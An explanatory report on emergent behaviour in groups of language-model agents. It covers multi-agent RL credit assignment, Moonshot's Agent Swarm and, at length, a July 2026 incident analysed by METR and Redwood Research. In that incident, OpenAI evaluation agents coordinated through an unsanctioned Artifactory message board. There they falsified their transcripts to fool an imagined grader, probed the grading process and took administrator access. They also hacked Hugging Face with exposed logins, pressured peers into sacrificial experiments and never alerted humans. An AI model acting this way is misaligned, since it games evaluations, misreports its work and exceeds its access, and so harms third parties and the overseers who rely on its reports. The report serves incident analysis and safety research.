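# Emergent intelligence and agency in groups of language-model agents

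## What it means for a group of agents to do something it was not trained to do

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment (a token), picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers mostly train and test these models one at a time, but many copies often run at once in use. Groups of them sometimes do things that nobody specified and that no copy does alone, such as dividing up work, settling on shared conventions or adopting one another's goals. The most serious case so far came in July 2026. According to the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research (2026), agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

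Whether a group's behaviour is new in an interesting sense depends on what the developers built and rewarded. Models that learned teamwork in training are doing what they were trained to do when they work as a team. To distinguish this case from others, we need to know how a model comes to act and what its training pushes it towards.

### From text predictor to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with a task and some tools, such as a command line or web search. The program executes any command in the model's text, appends the result to the text so far and calls the model again, until the model outputs that the task is finished or reaches a limit. The accumulated text (task, reasoning, commands, results) is the agent's context. The agent's only other source of information is its weights, the billions of numbers set by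 training that determine how the model responds.

An instance is one running copy of a model. A thousand instances can share the same weights and differ only in task and context. They then have the same skills and tendencies, but what one finds out reaches the others only if something adds it to their contexts. When a run ends, its context is normally lost.

### Attempt, score, update

Developers add a later stage of training, post-training reinforcement learning, because predicting text does not by itself make a model good at finishing tasks. The training system gives the model a task, such as repairing a program that fails its tests, and lets it try, usually several times from the same starting point. The record of one try, from the first token to the last tool result, is called a run. A grader then gives each run a number, which might be 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0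 if it fails. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring runs more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model and a new batch of tasks.

In symbols, the quantity that this cycle raises is the expected reward of one agent's own run:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the behaviour that those weights produce, τ for a run and R(τ) for its score. The simplest way of raising J, an algorithm named REINFORCE, moves the weights in the direction

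$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R(\tau) - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

where a_t is the model's choice at step t, h_t is the context at that moment and b is a baseline, roughly the score one would have expected. A run that beats the baseline makes all of its own choices more likely, including choices that contributed nothing. Over many runs most of these stray pushes cancel, because useless steps turn up in failed runs too.

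According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), the two dominant algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. PPO learns to estimate it, while GRPO takes several runs from the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The other runs in a GRPO group serve only as a baseline, so an attempt earns no credit for helping them. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its score is far above the average, and the update strengthens it. If that attempt had somehow helped the other seven succeed as well, all eight would score 1, none would differ from the average, and the update would not strengthen the helpful attempt.

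### Rewarding a team

A joint objective replaces the score of one run by a score for the whole set:

$$J(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n)\big]$$

This is the cooperative setting of classical multi-agent research, which Zhang restates formally: each agent sees only its own observations and picks its own actions, while a single shared reward depends on all the agents' actions. An agent can now earn reward by making another agent's work easier. But credit becomes hard to assign, because when training spreads one final reward evenly over a long record of many agents' actions, the contribution of any single decision is hard to distinguish from noise.

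One recent attempt to solve the credit problem comes from Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*. They trained three small models, a Logger, a Miner and a Smith, to obtain an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. At each turn every agent submits a bid between 0 and 1, and the highest bidder acts. Rewards then flow backwards through the episode. If r_t is the reward that arrives at turn t and b_t the winning bid, the accumulated value and the acting agent's credit are

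$$v_t = r_t + b_{t+1}v_{t+1}, \qquad \text{credit}_t = (1-b_t)\,v_t$$

In an invented two-turn episode, the Logger wins the first turn with a bid of 0.5 and gathers wood, for no reward. The Smith wins the second with a bid of 0.8 and crafts a table, for a reward of 6. The Smith keeps a fifth of the reward, 1.2, and passes 4.8 back to the Logger. The Logger keeps half of that, 2.4, and the rest goes to no one. Training strengthens gathering wood, even though it earned nothing at the time, because another agent used the wood to earn a reward.

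On 32 game worlds not used in training, the trio averaged a reward of 41.5, against 20.3 for a single agent trained with the same amount of computation (though the trio has three sets of weights and the single agent has one). The trio also divided its turns differently after reinforcement learning, although Xu and colleagues had not written a schedule into the system. Late in an episode, the Logger's share of the turns fell from about 80% to 45%, and the Miner's rose from about 10% to 40%.

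### Teamwork by design

Zhang considers Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the clearest public example of a commercial model trained to direct others. It first appeared in January 2026 with the model Kimi K2.5. One agent, the orchestrator, receives the task, creates sub-agents, divides the work among them and combines their results. The current version runs on Kimi K3 and coordinates up to 300 sub-agents, according to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm*.

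Only the coach learns. As the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains, the developers froze the sub-agents' weights and treated whatever they returned as part of the orchestrator's surroundings, much like the output of a search engine. They did so to avoid the credit problem, since a correct final answer does not show that every sub-agent worked well, and a wrong one does not show that they all failed. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

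$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term scores the result. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents at all, because early in training an orchestrator tends to revert to doing everything alone. It could exploit this reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so the middle term rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The developers reduced both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training, so by the end the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

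The Kimi Team also counted time in a way that favours dividing work evenly. The time for each stage is the number of steps the orchestrator takes plus the number taken by the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps. If the same 52 sub-agent steps are divided into 17, 17 and 18, it counts as 19. By the company's own figures, the swarm took up to 4.5 times less time than a single agent on broad web searches and raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%. An outside benchmark, *SwarmBench* (2026), suggests that running many sub-agents and benefiting from them are separate skills. K2.5 kept more sub-agents busy at once than any other model, but its speed-up was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

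Mathematically, this is much closer to the single-agent objective than to the joint one, even though it involves many agents. Training changes one set of weights in response to the score of one agent's run, and the other agents are part of the environment. The academic system *E³-Orch* (2026) uses the same arrangement. It seems a sensible engineering choice, but it means that "trained for teamwork" can refer to quite different things, and that frozen sub-agents learn nothing about helping one another.

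Outsiders cannot tell which training objective was used for most commercial systems. Zhang notes that the public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two widely used coding products that run agents in parallel, do not disclose whether the agents were trained to coordinate. OpenAI has since written in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, but that in some fraction of samples they may delegate work to other agents and communicate with them.

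### Three tests

In the rest of this report, a property of a group is emergent if nobody specified it for the group and the members do not show it when they run alone. In an older use of the word, AI researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones turn out to have it. That use compares models of different sizes, while the one here compares instances of the same model when they can affect one another and when they cannot.

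The definition yields two tests, and the phrase "not trained to" adds another. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Was the behaviour unspecified by the designers?** The evidence lies in the prompts, the tools, the assigned roles and the rules of the environment. Specification comes in degrees. The Kimi Team's training prompts never told the orchestrator to work in parallel, but the team chose tasks that were hard to finish any other way and, for a time, paid for parallel work directly. Only the particular split that the orchestrator picks on a given day is its own.

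2. **Was it unrewarded in training?** Here one needs the reward and, ideally, the training records. Designers can reward things they never wanted. The crowds of pointless sub-agents are a case in point: the designers did not ask for them, and the payment for creating sub-agents rewarded them anyway. The changing division of turns among Logger, Miner and Smith is a more welcome instance of the same thing, since nobody wrote it down and the collective reward shaped it.

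3. **Is it absent when one instance runs alone?** This calls for an experiment, and the question has to be one that a lone instance could in principle answer either way. Messages between agents are absent from a solitary run by definition, which proves nothing. A skill, a bias or a solved problem is a fairer subject. So is the comparison only if the lone instance gets as much computation as the group had.

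Synergy, meaning information about an outcome that several agents carry jointly and none carries alone, is easy to confuse with passing the third test. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for synergy to determine whether a set of agents is a mere aggregate or an integrated collective. Synergy is evidence of structure inside the group, but Riedl says explicitly that the study does not try to establish that a team outperforms a solo agent. A group could therefore show synergy and still achieve nothing that one instance could not.

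An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Two instances of one model, A and B, work in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). A has to repair a program and B has to find a fault in a database. Both install software from a shared folder, where B has left a request for help. A finds the request, spends a fifth of its steps on B's problem and puts the solution in the folder. Suppose this help lowers A's chance of success from 50% to 45% and raises B's from 20% to 50%.

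No prompt, role or tool description mentioned helping, so the behaviour passes the first test. Whether it passes the second depends on how the instances were trained. If training only ever scored each run by its own result, a detour of this kind lowered the helper's expected reward by 0.05. Training will if anything have discouraged it, so the behaviour passes. If some training episodes instead scored the two instances by the sum of their results, the same detour raised the expected reward by 0.25 (a gain of 0.30 for B less the loss of 0.05 for A), and training will have strengthened it. A's conduct is the same under both training histories, but under the second it is a learned skill applied in a new setting, so the behaviour fails the test.

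If the episode had happened during training with individual scoring, B's decision to look in the folder would also have raised B's own score. The update would then have encouraged reading what others leave there without similarly encouraging writing it.

The third test would remove B and leave the same request in the folder as an old file that nobody is waiting on. If A still drops its task to solve the problem, the behaviour belongs to the single instance, which is merely easy to distract. If A helps only when a live peer can answer, there is at least something for a theory of groups to explain. The example is invented but plausible. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents considered helping a peer while noting in its reasoning that "our task doesn't benefit".

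The second test will cause the most trouble in practice, because training generalises. A model that learned to cooperate where cooperation was rewarded may go on cooperating where it is not, and OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised collaboration during training started this way. Whether such behaviour counts as "unrewarded" depends partly on how the word is defined, so it seems most useful to ask separately whether training rewarded this exact behaviour and whether it rewarded a similar one, and to answer both questions where the evidence allows. Whether a group that passes all the tests is itself an agent is a separate question for theories of group agency.

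### What has to be in place first

Instances that cannot affect one another are just separate runs. For anything to emerge, a group needs a channel through which one instance's actions change what another sees. Designers may provide a channel deliberately, such as a messaging tool, or leave one open by oversight, like the shared folder above. A channel can also carry very little information. Riedl's agents exchange no messages and are connected only by a signal, the same for the whole group, indicating whether the sum of their guesses was too high or too low.

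A group also needs memory. Weights normally stay fixed while agents work, and a context ends with its run, so the group has to keep whatever it builds up in files, in a message store or in the contexts of instances that are still running. With a lasting store, an instance that starts on Thursday can continue the work of one that stopped on Tuesday.

Then the instances need a reason to use what is available. Instructions or habits from earlier training can supply one, and the task itself may be enough. An instance pursuing only its own result has reason to read what others have left, since the answer might be there. It has less reason to write, but notes may be useful to it later, and OpenAI found that its agents' unauthorised communication often began with such a note, which other agents then noticed.

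## How OpenAI's isolated agents formed a working collective in July 2026

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the first such note dates from 12 May 2026. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not download. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a message where others could find it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

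The agent wrote this message to Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software without reaching the public internet. Many agents used the store with the same login, so they could exchange messages through it as they could through a shared folder. On 13 May, other agents found similar notes and began adding their own. The login OpenAI had given them allowed this, so they did not need to break into anything.

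Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised board. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. By OpenAI's account, some staff had seen the board, but the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of it or its significance. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes two months of hacking "without anyone realizing" what the agents were doing, which is not quite right by that account.

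The first board ended by accident. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down. Responders investigating the outage found that someone had gained administrator access (it turned out to be the agents), and on 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased every message. Evaluations of hacking skill resumed on 7 July. Agents were posting again the next day, perhaps so soon because OpenAI had trained many of them while the first board was in use.

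### A request for ideas

The agents that rebuilt the board were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not actually let anyone in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

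OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks at once and meant them to work in isolation. Some had budgets large enough to run for days. Most of what outsiders know about the following week comes from two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, whom OpenAI let into its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events from the messages on the board and the transcripts of the agents that used it.

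An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, founded the main board. It had found that it could create folders in Artifactory and put text in their names. About seven hours later it concluded that its task was impossible. By then it had also noticed many other agents using the same store, so at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July it created a folder with a request for help in its name, ending in "SEEK_IDEA". The name began with "zz", probably because the agents' usual listing tool sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, which put "zz" at the top. The agents that posted after it used the same prefix.

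OpenAI's timeline puts the first message on the rebuilt store at 16:01, seven hours earlier. Both times may well be right, since the founder made some test folders when it first learned how, and OpenAI may be counting one of those. A smaller board had also been running elsewhere in Artifactory for about five hours. The founder did not know about it, and the new board quickly became more popular.

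Three hours after the first request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Some of this growth came from agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, which found the board already busy. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of the internal research model, and the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

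The founder apparently did not realise what it had started. In its reasoning, it expressed amazement that so many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

Wijk and colleagues found that just over half of the messages on the board shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. Only about a twentieth explicitly coordinated work, such as claims, plans and vetoes. These shares are approximate because the investigators sorted messages by their opening words.

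### A problem they all had in common

Within hours of the board's founding, agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. They did not think this was enough, because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that an automated grader would read each agent's transcript and disqualify a flag obtained the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their computed flag called themselves "poisoned", since they expected the grader to find it in their transcripts.

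This belief gave agents with many different tasks the same problem. Anything that made an illegitimate flag look legitimate would help all of them. They worked on three approaches: swapping the program under attack for an easier version, altering the records of their own actions, and interfering with the grading. By 10 July, most of the messages on the board were about these projects.

### A successor with a larger budget

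About ten hours after the founder's first message, an agent with the same task found the board. It introduced itself, said that it had a much larger budget left (OpenAI redacted the figures) and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over its research, so it compressed its findings into a file and posted the file in pieces, with an explanation of where the flag problem stood. After reading the notes, the newcomer concluded that it could skip an inspection the founder had already made.

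No one appointed the successor, but it had the founder's notes and the budget to act on them, and it began to organise. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned. In one early message, it listed which parts of a system it was already studying and suggested that another agent take two other parts. It handed out 31 assignments within about five hours of arriving, and eventually hundreds.

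While it was active, the successor sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. The share was nearer 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators became more active. Wijk and colleagues warn that these percentages combine two different ways of recognising an assignment. They also traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents. Nine had at some point received work that started with the successor, either directly or through an agent that passed on part of its own job. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

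The successor made about one in ten of the assignments on the board, which is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200 but never put it at the top of a hierarchy. Agents with the same task formed small teams, while others took ownership of a project or joined what they called a "lane". The successor's assignments worked because agents chose to accept them, and it could not punish a refusal.

### Recruiters and volunteers

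Some of the experiments the group wanted were likely to crash the agent that ran them or ruin its chances on its own task. The successor therefore turned some long-running agents into recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

The recruiters could be insistent. One volunteer promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, that the result would save "hundreds", and ended with "please honor commit". The volunteer's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but the investigators could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

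The agents' attempts to find out how the grader worked are the best example of their collaboration. Grading started only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so no agent could watch it. On 9 July an agent called 49903 suggested that agents about to submit could leave a process running that would report to the board when grading began. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this immediately. Some triggered their reports by mistake and apologised to the board. A few got a message through that clearly came from the real grading process, but it contained very little information, and interest faded.

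The successor then revived the project by assigning a series of new owners and telling them to recruit volunteers. None of the recruits on 10 July seem to have succeeded. Early on 11 July a volunteer called URI23816B looked especially promising, and a dozen or more agents sent it suggestions, files and corrections. After it submitted and shut down, the beginning of the command that OpenAI used to start the grader appeared on the board. Later agents used this fragment in their own attempts.

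Agent 49903, which had the original idea, never contributed a result. It decided that the risk to its task was too great for such a small gain and removed its reporting script minutes before submitting.

### Holds and vetoes

Hundreds of agents working on the same files interfered with one another, so they developed rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file, ask others to HOLD while it worked, or VETO another agent's plan. Nothing enforced these rules, but agents often followed them.

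In one case a team had prepared a replacement for a target program, and only one agent, which the team called B, was allowed to write it to the shared store. The file disappeared and B did not respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" it reasoned. It found an earlier case in which another agent had waited and then stepped in, and decided to do the same. It announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the copy. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

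A veto could also stop an agent from doing something it was able to do. One agent noticed that a computer the group had broken into held email credentials, and asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

The rules did not always keep the agents in check. A different agent found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was free to see what they opened, because the board had issued no HOLD against using them. The board's rules settled who could do what within the group, and some agents came to treat them as the rules that mattered. Some agents that came across a security problem reported it to the board. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three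 and six, none of which did so.

### Mailboxes and signatures

As the board filled up, finding anything on it became slow. By the evening of 9 July, a list of its top-level entries alone took up 14 megabytes. At 21:13 an agent created a folder to serve as its personal mailbox and asked others to put their replies there, but none did. About five hours later a second agent had the same problem and tried the same solution, apparently without knowing about the first attempt. It noted in its reasoning that this was not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one.

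The second attempt caught on slowly. Minutes after creating its inbox, the agent tried to reply to a colleague in the same way and found that the colleague had no inbox. The colleague took about five hours to write to the agent's inbox. About eight hours after that inbox appeared, another agent opened one, and seven minutes later yet another looked at it, decided to copy the idea and created its own. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. The copied inbox eventually held 124 entries, and by the end of 13 July about 19,500 messages on the board had used a mailbox.

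Signed messages spread much faster. Anyone could post under any name, and around 07:00 on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. At 07:33 a coordinator called CDA23 published a cryptographic key and said it would sign its future instructions to go ahead. Only the holder of the matching private key can produce such a signature, so other agents could check that two messages came from the same source, but not who that source was.

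By 09:51 that morning, 19 agents had published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and picked up the practice from what was still there. At least one agent, however, seems to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

### The turn to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face started as a side project. On the morning of 9 July, the founder came across a restricted dataset on the company's site that it thought might be useful, and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. A day later, an agent called 38148c found and posted working logins that their owners had exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. Another agent reproduced the result and posted its version on the board.

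At that point the group changed direction. An agent that had been working on the grader switched projects, posted an alert and set up a place on the board for the new work. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours, over 90% joined the attack, some only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face, and a few new coordinators were assigning agents to lanes.

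The agents do not seem to have needed an order to join. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that nearly all of them hoped to learn something about the grader, while only 25 had a direct assignment or a division of labour as one of their reasons. The successor, which had organised much of the earlier work, sent some assignments but was not one of the main coordinators. It seems to have lost interest after the agents it sent to look for a link between Hugging Face and the ExploitGym targets found none.

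At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators think some outside process shut the agents down, but they do not know what it was. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

The board remained in use after its organisers were gone. On 13 July the remaining agents resumed attacking Artifactory and obtained administrator access. On 19 July, OpenAI reports, agents running a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain that access. A security alert that day led OpenAI to shut down the evaluation. The next day its staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and worked out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging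 Face.

### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. The agents built easier versions of many target programs and got them into Artifactory's cache. They learned part of how the grader ran. They also developed tools to falsify the records of their actions, and built shared systems for reaching the internet and monitoring their environment.

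This is a judgement, since nobody tested how far one agent would get with the combined budget of the 1,200, or how far 1,200 agents would get if they really were isolated. The investigators acknowledge that they would need further experiments to tell how hard some of these milestones were. They also find it difficult to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

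The case for a group is strongest for learning about the grader. An agent stops existing once it submits its answer, so it cannot learn from what happens next, however large its budget was. Similarly, an agent cannot learn from an experiment that destroys it. A group can learn from both if some members are willing to submit or run the experiment first and others are still there to read the result.

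The case for emergence is weaker for the altered records. On the afternoon of 9 July an agent announced that it had made its transcript show false output, and many others copied the method. But at least three agents seem to have done something similar earlier and without help, unless the reconstructed times are wrong. Their methods did not spread, possibly because they never posted a version that others could easily use. By the end of the day at least 30 agents had altered their records, and over the next two days several of them improved the method. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain altered entries, and all those the investigators found were small tests. One agent could evidently take the first step alone. The group added quick distribution and a series of improvements by different members, though a single agent with enough time might have made those improvements too.

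Both individual agents and the group contributed to the attack. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from their first command on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A few agents made the decisive discoveries, and one of them, 38148c, made two. Because there were hundreds of agents, the group put each discovery to use in many places almost immediately. It is unknown whether one agent would have got as far in a month.

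### What went wrong

Despite all this activity, the agents did not find a general way past the grader during the period that the investigators studied.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's grader did not read transcripts, so an agent could have submitted its computed flag on the first evening and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, and broke into another company's systems partly in the hope of learning more about it.

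The mistake survived because only a score could have corrected it, and an agent received its score after it had shut down. The group's one way around this was the reports from after submission, which never revealed whether an agent had passed. Meanwhile, each new agent learned about the strict grader from its predecessors' notes, and the founder's hand-over to the successor presented the claim as an established fact. Efficient sharing spread errors as well as findings, and most of the agents were copies of the same model and had read the same paper.

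The plan to swap the target programs may have been just as futile. The most influential post of the week, by the investigators' measure, was code for placing substitute programs in Artifactory's cache. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems loaded one, and Wijk and colleagues think it plausible that the targets would never have come from that cache.

Other theories failed more visibly. The agents' virtual computers occasionally reset to an earlier state, and the agents badly wanted to know why, because they thought a reset might load one of their substitute programs. They first blamed memory errors, until other agents reported resets with no memory problem. Then one agent decided on very little evidence that the resets were periodic and told its colleagues to prepare for the next wave, which did not come. Two days later, another agent made a similar prediction, also wrong, and persuaded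 some agents to hurry their experiments. These failures led one agent to build an automatic log of resets, which seems to have settled a minor question about how the resets worked.

The group lost some of its members during experiments. On 9 July an agent volunteered to try to force a reset and promised to report back, but never did. Over the next ten minutes other agents grew worried, and then told everyone not to repeat the test. That evening several volunteers in a different experiment fell silent together, and another agent again warned the rest to stop. Transcripts show that seven agents ended in the five minutes before that warning, more than in any other five-minute period for many hours before or after, although the investigators could not confirm that the experiment was responsible.

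The rules for avoiding conflict broke down too. One agent proposed a risky step and said it would go ahead unless someone objected, but it allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Only an agent reading the board at that moment could have replied, and none did. Another agent had asked everyone to HOLD while it prepared some shared code, then found that someone had overwritten the code. It rushed to change it back before the wrong version ran. Human organisations have these problems too, but they usually allow more than a minute for objections.

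### Six days on site

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI agreed with them on seven questions to investigate and set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence comes from the last week of that period. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

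The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and soon had about 285. When OpenAI checked the set of 285, it found that the set covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the investigators received a much broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To test the final set, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each one. They found the exact action that sent the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. They conclude that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

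Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, which they could only spot-check. They found that it had overlooked a large part of one dataset and invented differences between two others. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous".

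Wijk and colleagues worry that the model's summaries exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. The counts of messages, mailboxes and published keys are fairly safe from this problem, because they come from the board itself and anyone with the data could repeat them. The stories about recruiters, owners and vetoes depend more on which anecdotes the model chose and how it interpreted them. The quoted messages show that such roles existed, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the roles worked.

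OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. It also withheld the size of the agents' budgets and the number of resets. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but say they stand by their findings.

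According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts investigating this kind of incident to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's own researchers had less access than that here and could not run the internal research model at all. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers, so for now nobody can test how far one of these agents would have got alone.

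## Why the OpenAI agents cooperated, and what their training contributed

The agents explained many of their choices in their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the reasons given by each of the 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour, from about 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, its code or access to it | 97 |
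| Solutions, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons, with an average of between three and four. The tagging model, when it had to pick one main reason per agent, chose the grader for about 60% of the agents and solutions or earlier runs for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the tags closely.

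OpenAI's technical report instead describes the agents as trying to find solutions online, which is a more familiar form of cheating. The two accounts overlap, since the record of an old run might show both a solution and how the grader treated it. But the grader is the more plausible main target, because many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and they could compute the flag without one.

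The attack is weak evidence of the agents' attitude to one another, because joining it required little of them and might have helped them as well as everyone else. Only 21 agents gave helping others as a reason, and self-interest could explain the attack, since the agents had the same problem and went to the same place for an answer. Their behavior when helping the group put their own task at risk is a better test.

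### Giving up a task for the group

Agents faced that choice with the reports from after submission. An agent that left a process running to watch the grader might disrupt its own grading and would never see the result. One agent reasoned that such diagnostics were of no use to it but would go into a "shared pool", and concluded, "Still add."

Another agent, whose name began with EARLY, still had a very large budget when recruiters asked it to submit early for an experiment. It reasoned that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" (an oracle here is a reliable source of information about the grader). The others pressed it to go ahead, and it agreed because its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". The volunteer that tried to put off its experiment by two hours also wavered. In what it called an "emotional check", it noted that its gut was against throwing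 away its remaining budget, but then it decided that "continuity and fairness says go".

It is easy to read too much into these decisions. Suppose an agent takes a risk for the group when

$$w\,G > c$$

where c is the loss it expects on its own task, G is the gain it expects for the others and w is the weight it gives to their gain. In the best-documented cases the volunteers believed they were poisoned and bound to fail, so c was close to zero and any w above zero was enough. Their choices suggest that they gave the others some weight, or at least did what the others asked, but not how much weight they gave. Agent 49903, which withdrew its own script, thought that it still had something to lose. It put the chance that the script would help at under 5% and the risk to its task at perhaps over 20%.

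The volunteers were also wrong about c, since the real grader would have accepted a computed flag. The message urging the reluctant volunteer to keep its promise appears to be an instruction to submit a dummy answer instead. If the volunteer complied, it gave up full marks.

Apart from these sacrifices, agents usually gave up little to help others on the board. They posted discoveries that no longer mattered to their own task and passed on their notes as their budgets ran out. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered to run a process for another in return for the same favour, but these were a very small share of the activity. They also noticed no free-riding. Agents preferred work that would help them too, but none seems to have tried to get others to work on its task while doing nothing for theirs.

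There is no count of how many agents knowingly risked their task. The tags cover a defined group of 100, while the sacrifices are examples that an AI system picked from about 1,300 transcripts. These examples show that agents sometimes put the group first, but they are poor evidence of how often agents did so.

### How goals passed from agent to agent

The attack on Hugging Face began because the founder wanted one dataset. Once the founder had asked the board for a login, agents could pass the search for one to each other. Agent 38148c, which found working logins, reminded itself in its reasoning to report to an agent named MARB051, so MARB051 had probably given it the job. The next morning, MARB051 dropped its own project and used the board to organise the attack.

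By then the agents had reasons to act that didn't depend on the founder's. The successor that had organised much of the earlier work hoped Hugging Face also hosted the programs the agents had to attack, so that it could swap them for easier versions. JAN183411, the first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, knew that another agent had already searched for useful records of earlier runs and found none. It carried on because other logs might still contain something new, and because it could "help broader ecosystem". It then became one of the attack's main coordinators.

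The goal that spread among the agents, access to Hugging Face, was mostly a means that each agent could use for its own purpose. This probably made the goal easier to adopt, since the agents did not have to agree on why they wanted access. It also kept the project going when one reason failed. The successor seems to have lost interest once its own idea failed, but hundreds of others had different reasons to continue.

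Some agents adopted a goal because another agent asked them to. When the reluctant volunteer first agreed to its experiment, it reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Others looked at what was happening on the board and chose a way to take part. One newcomer, after remarking on the size of the swarm, wrote, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane."

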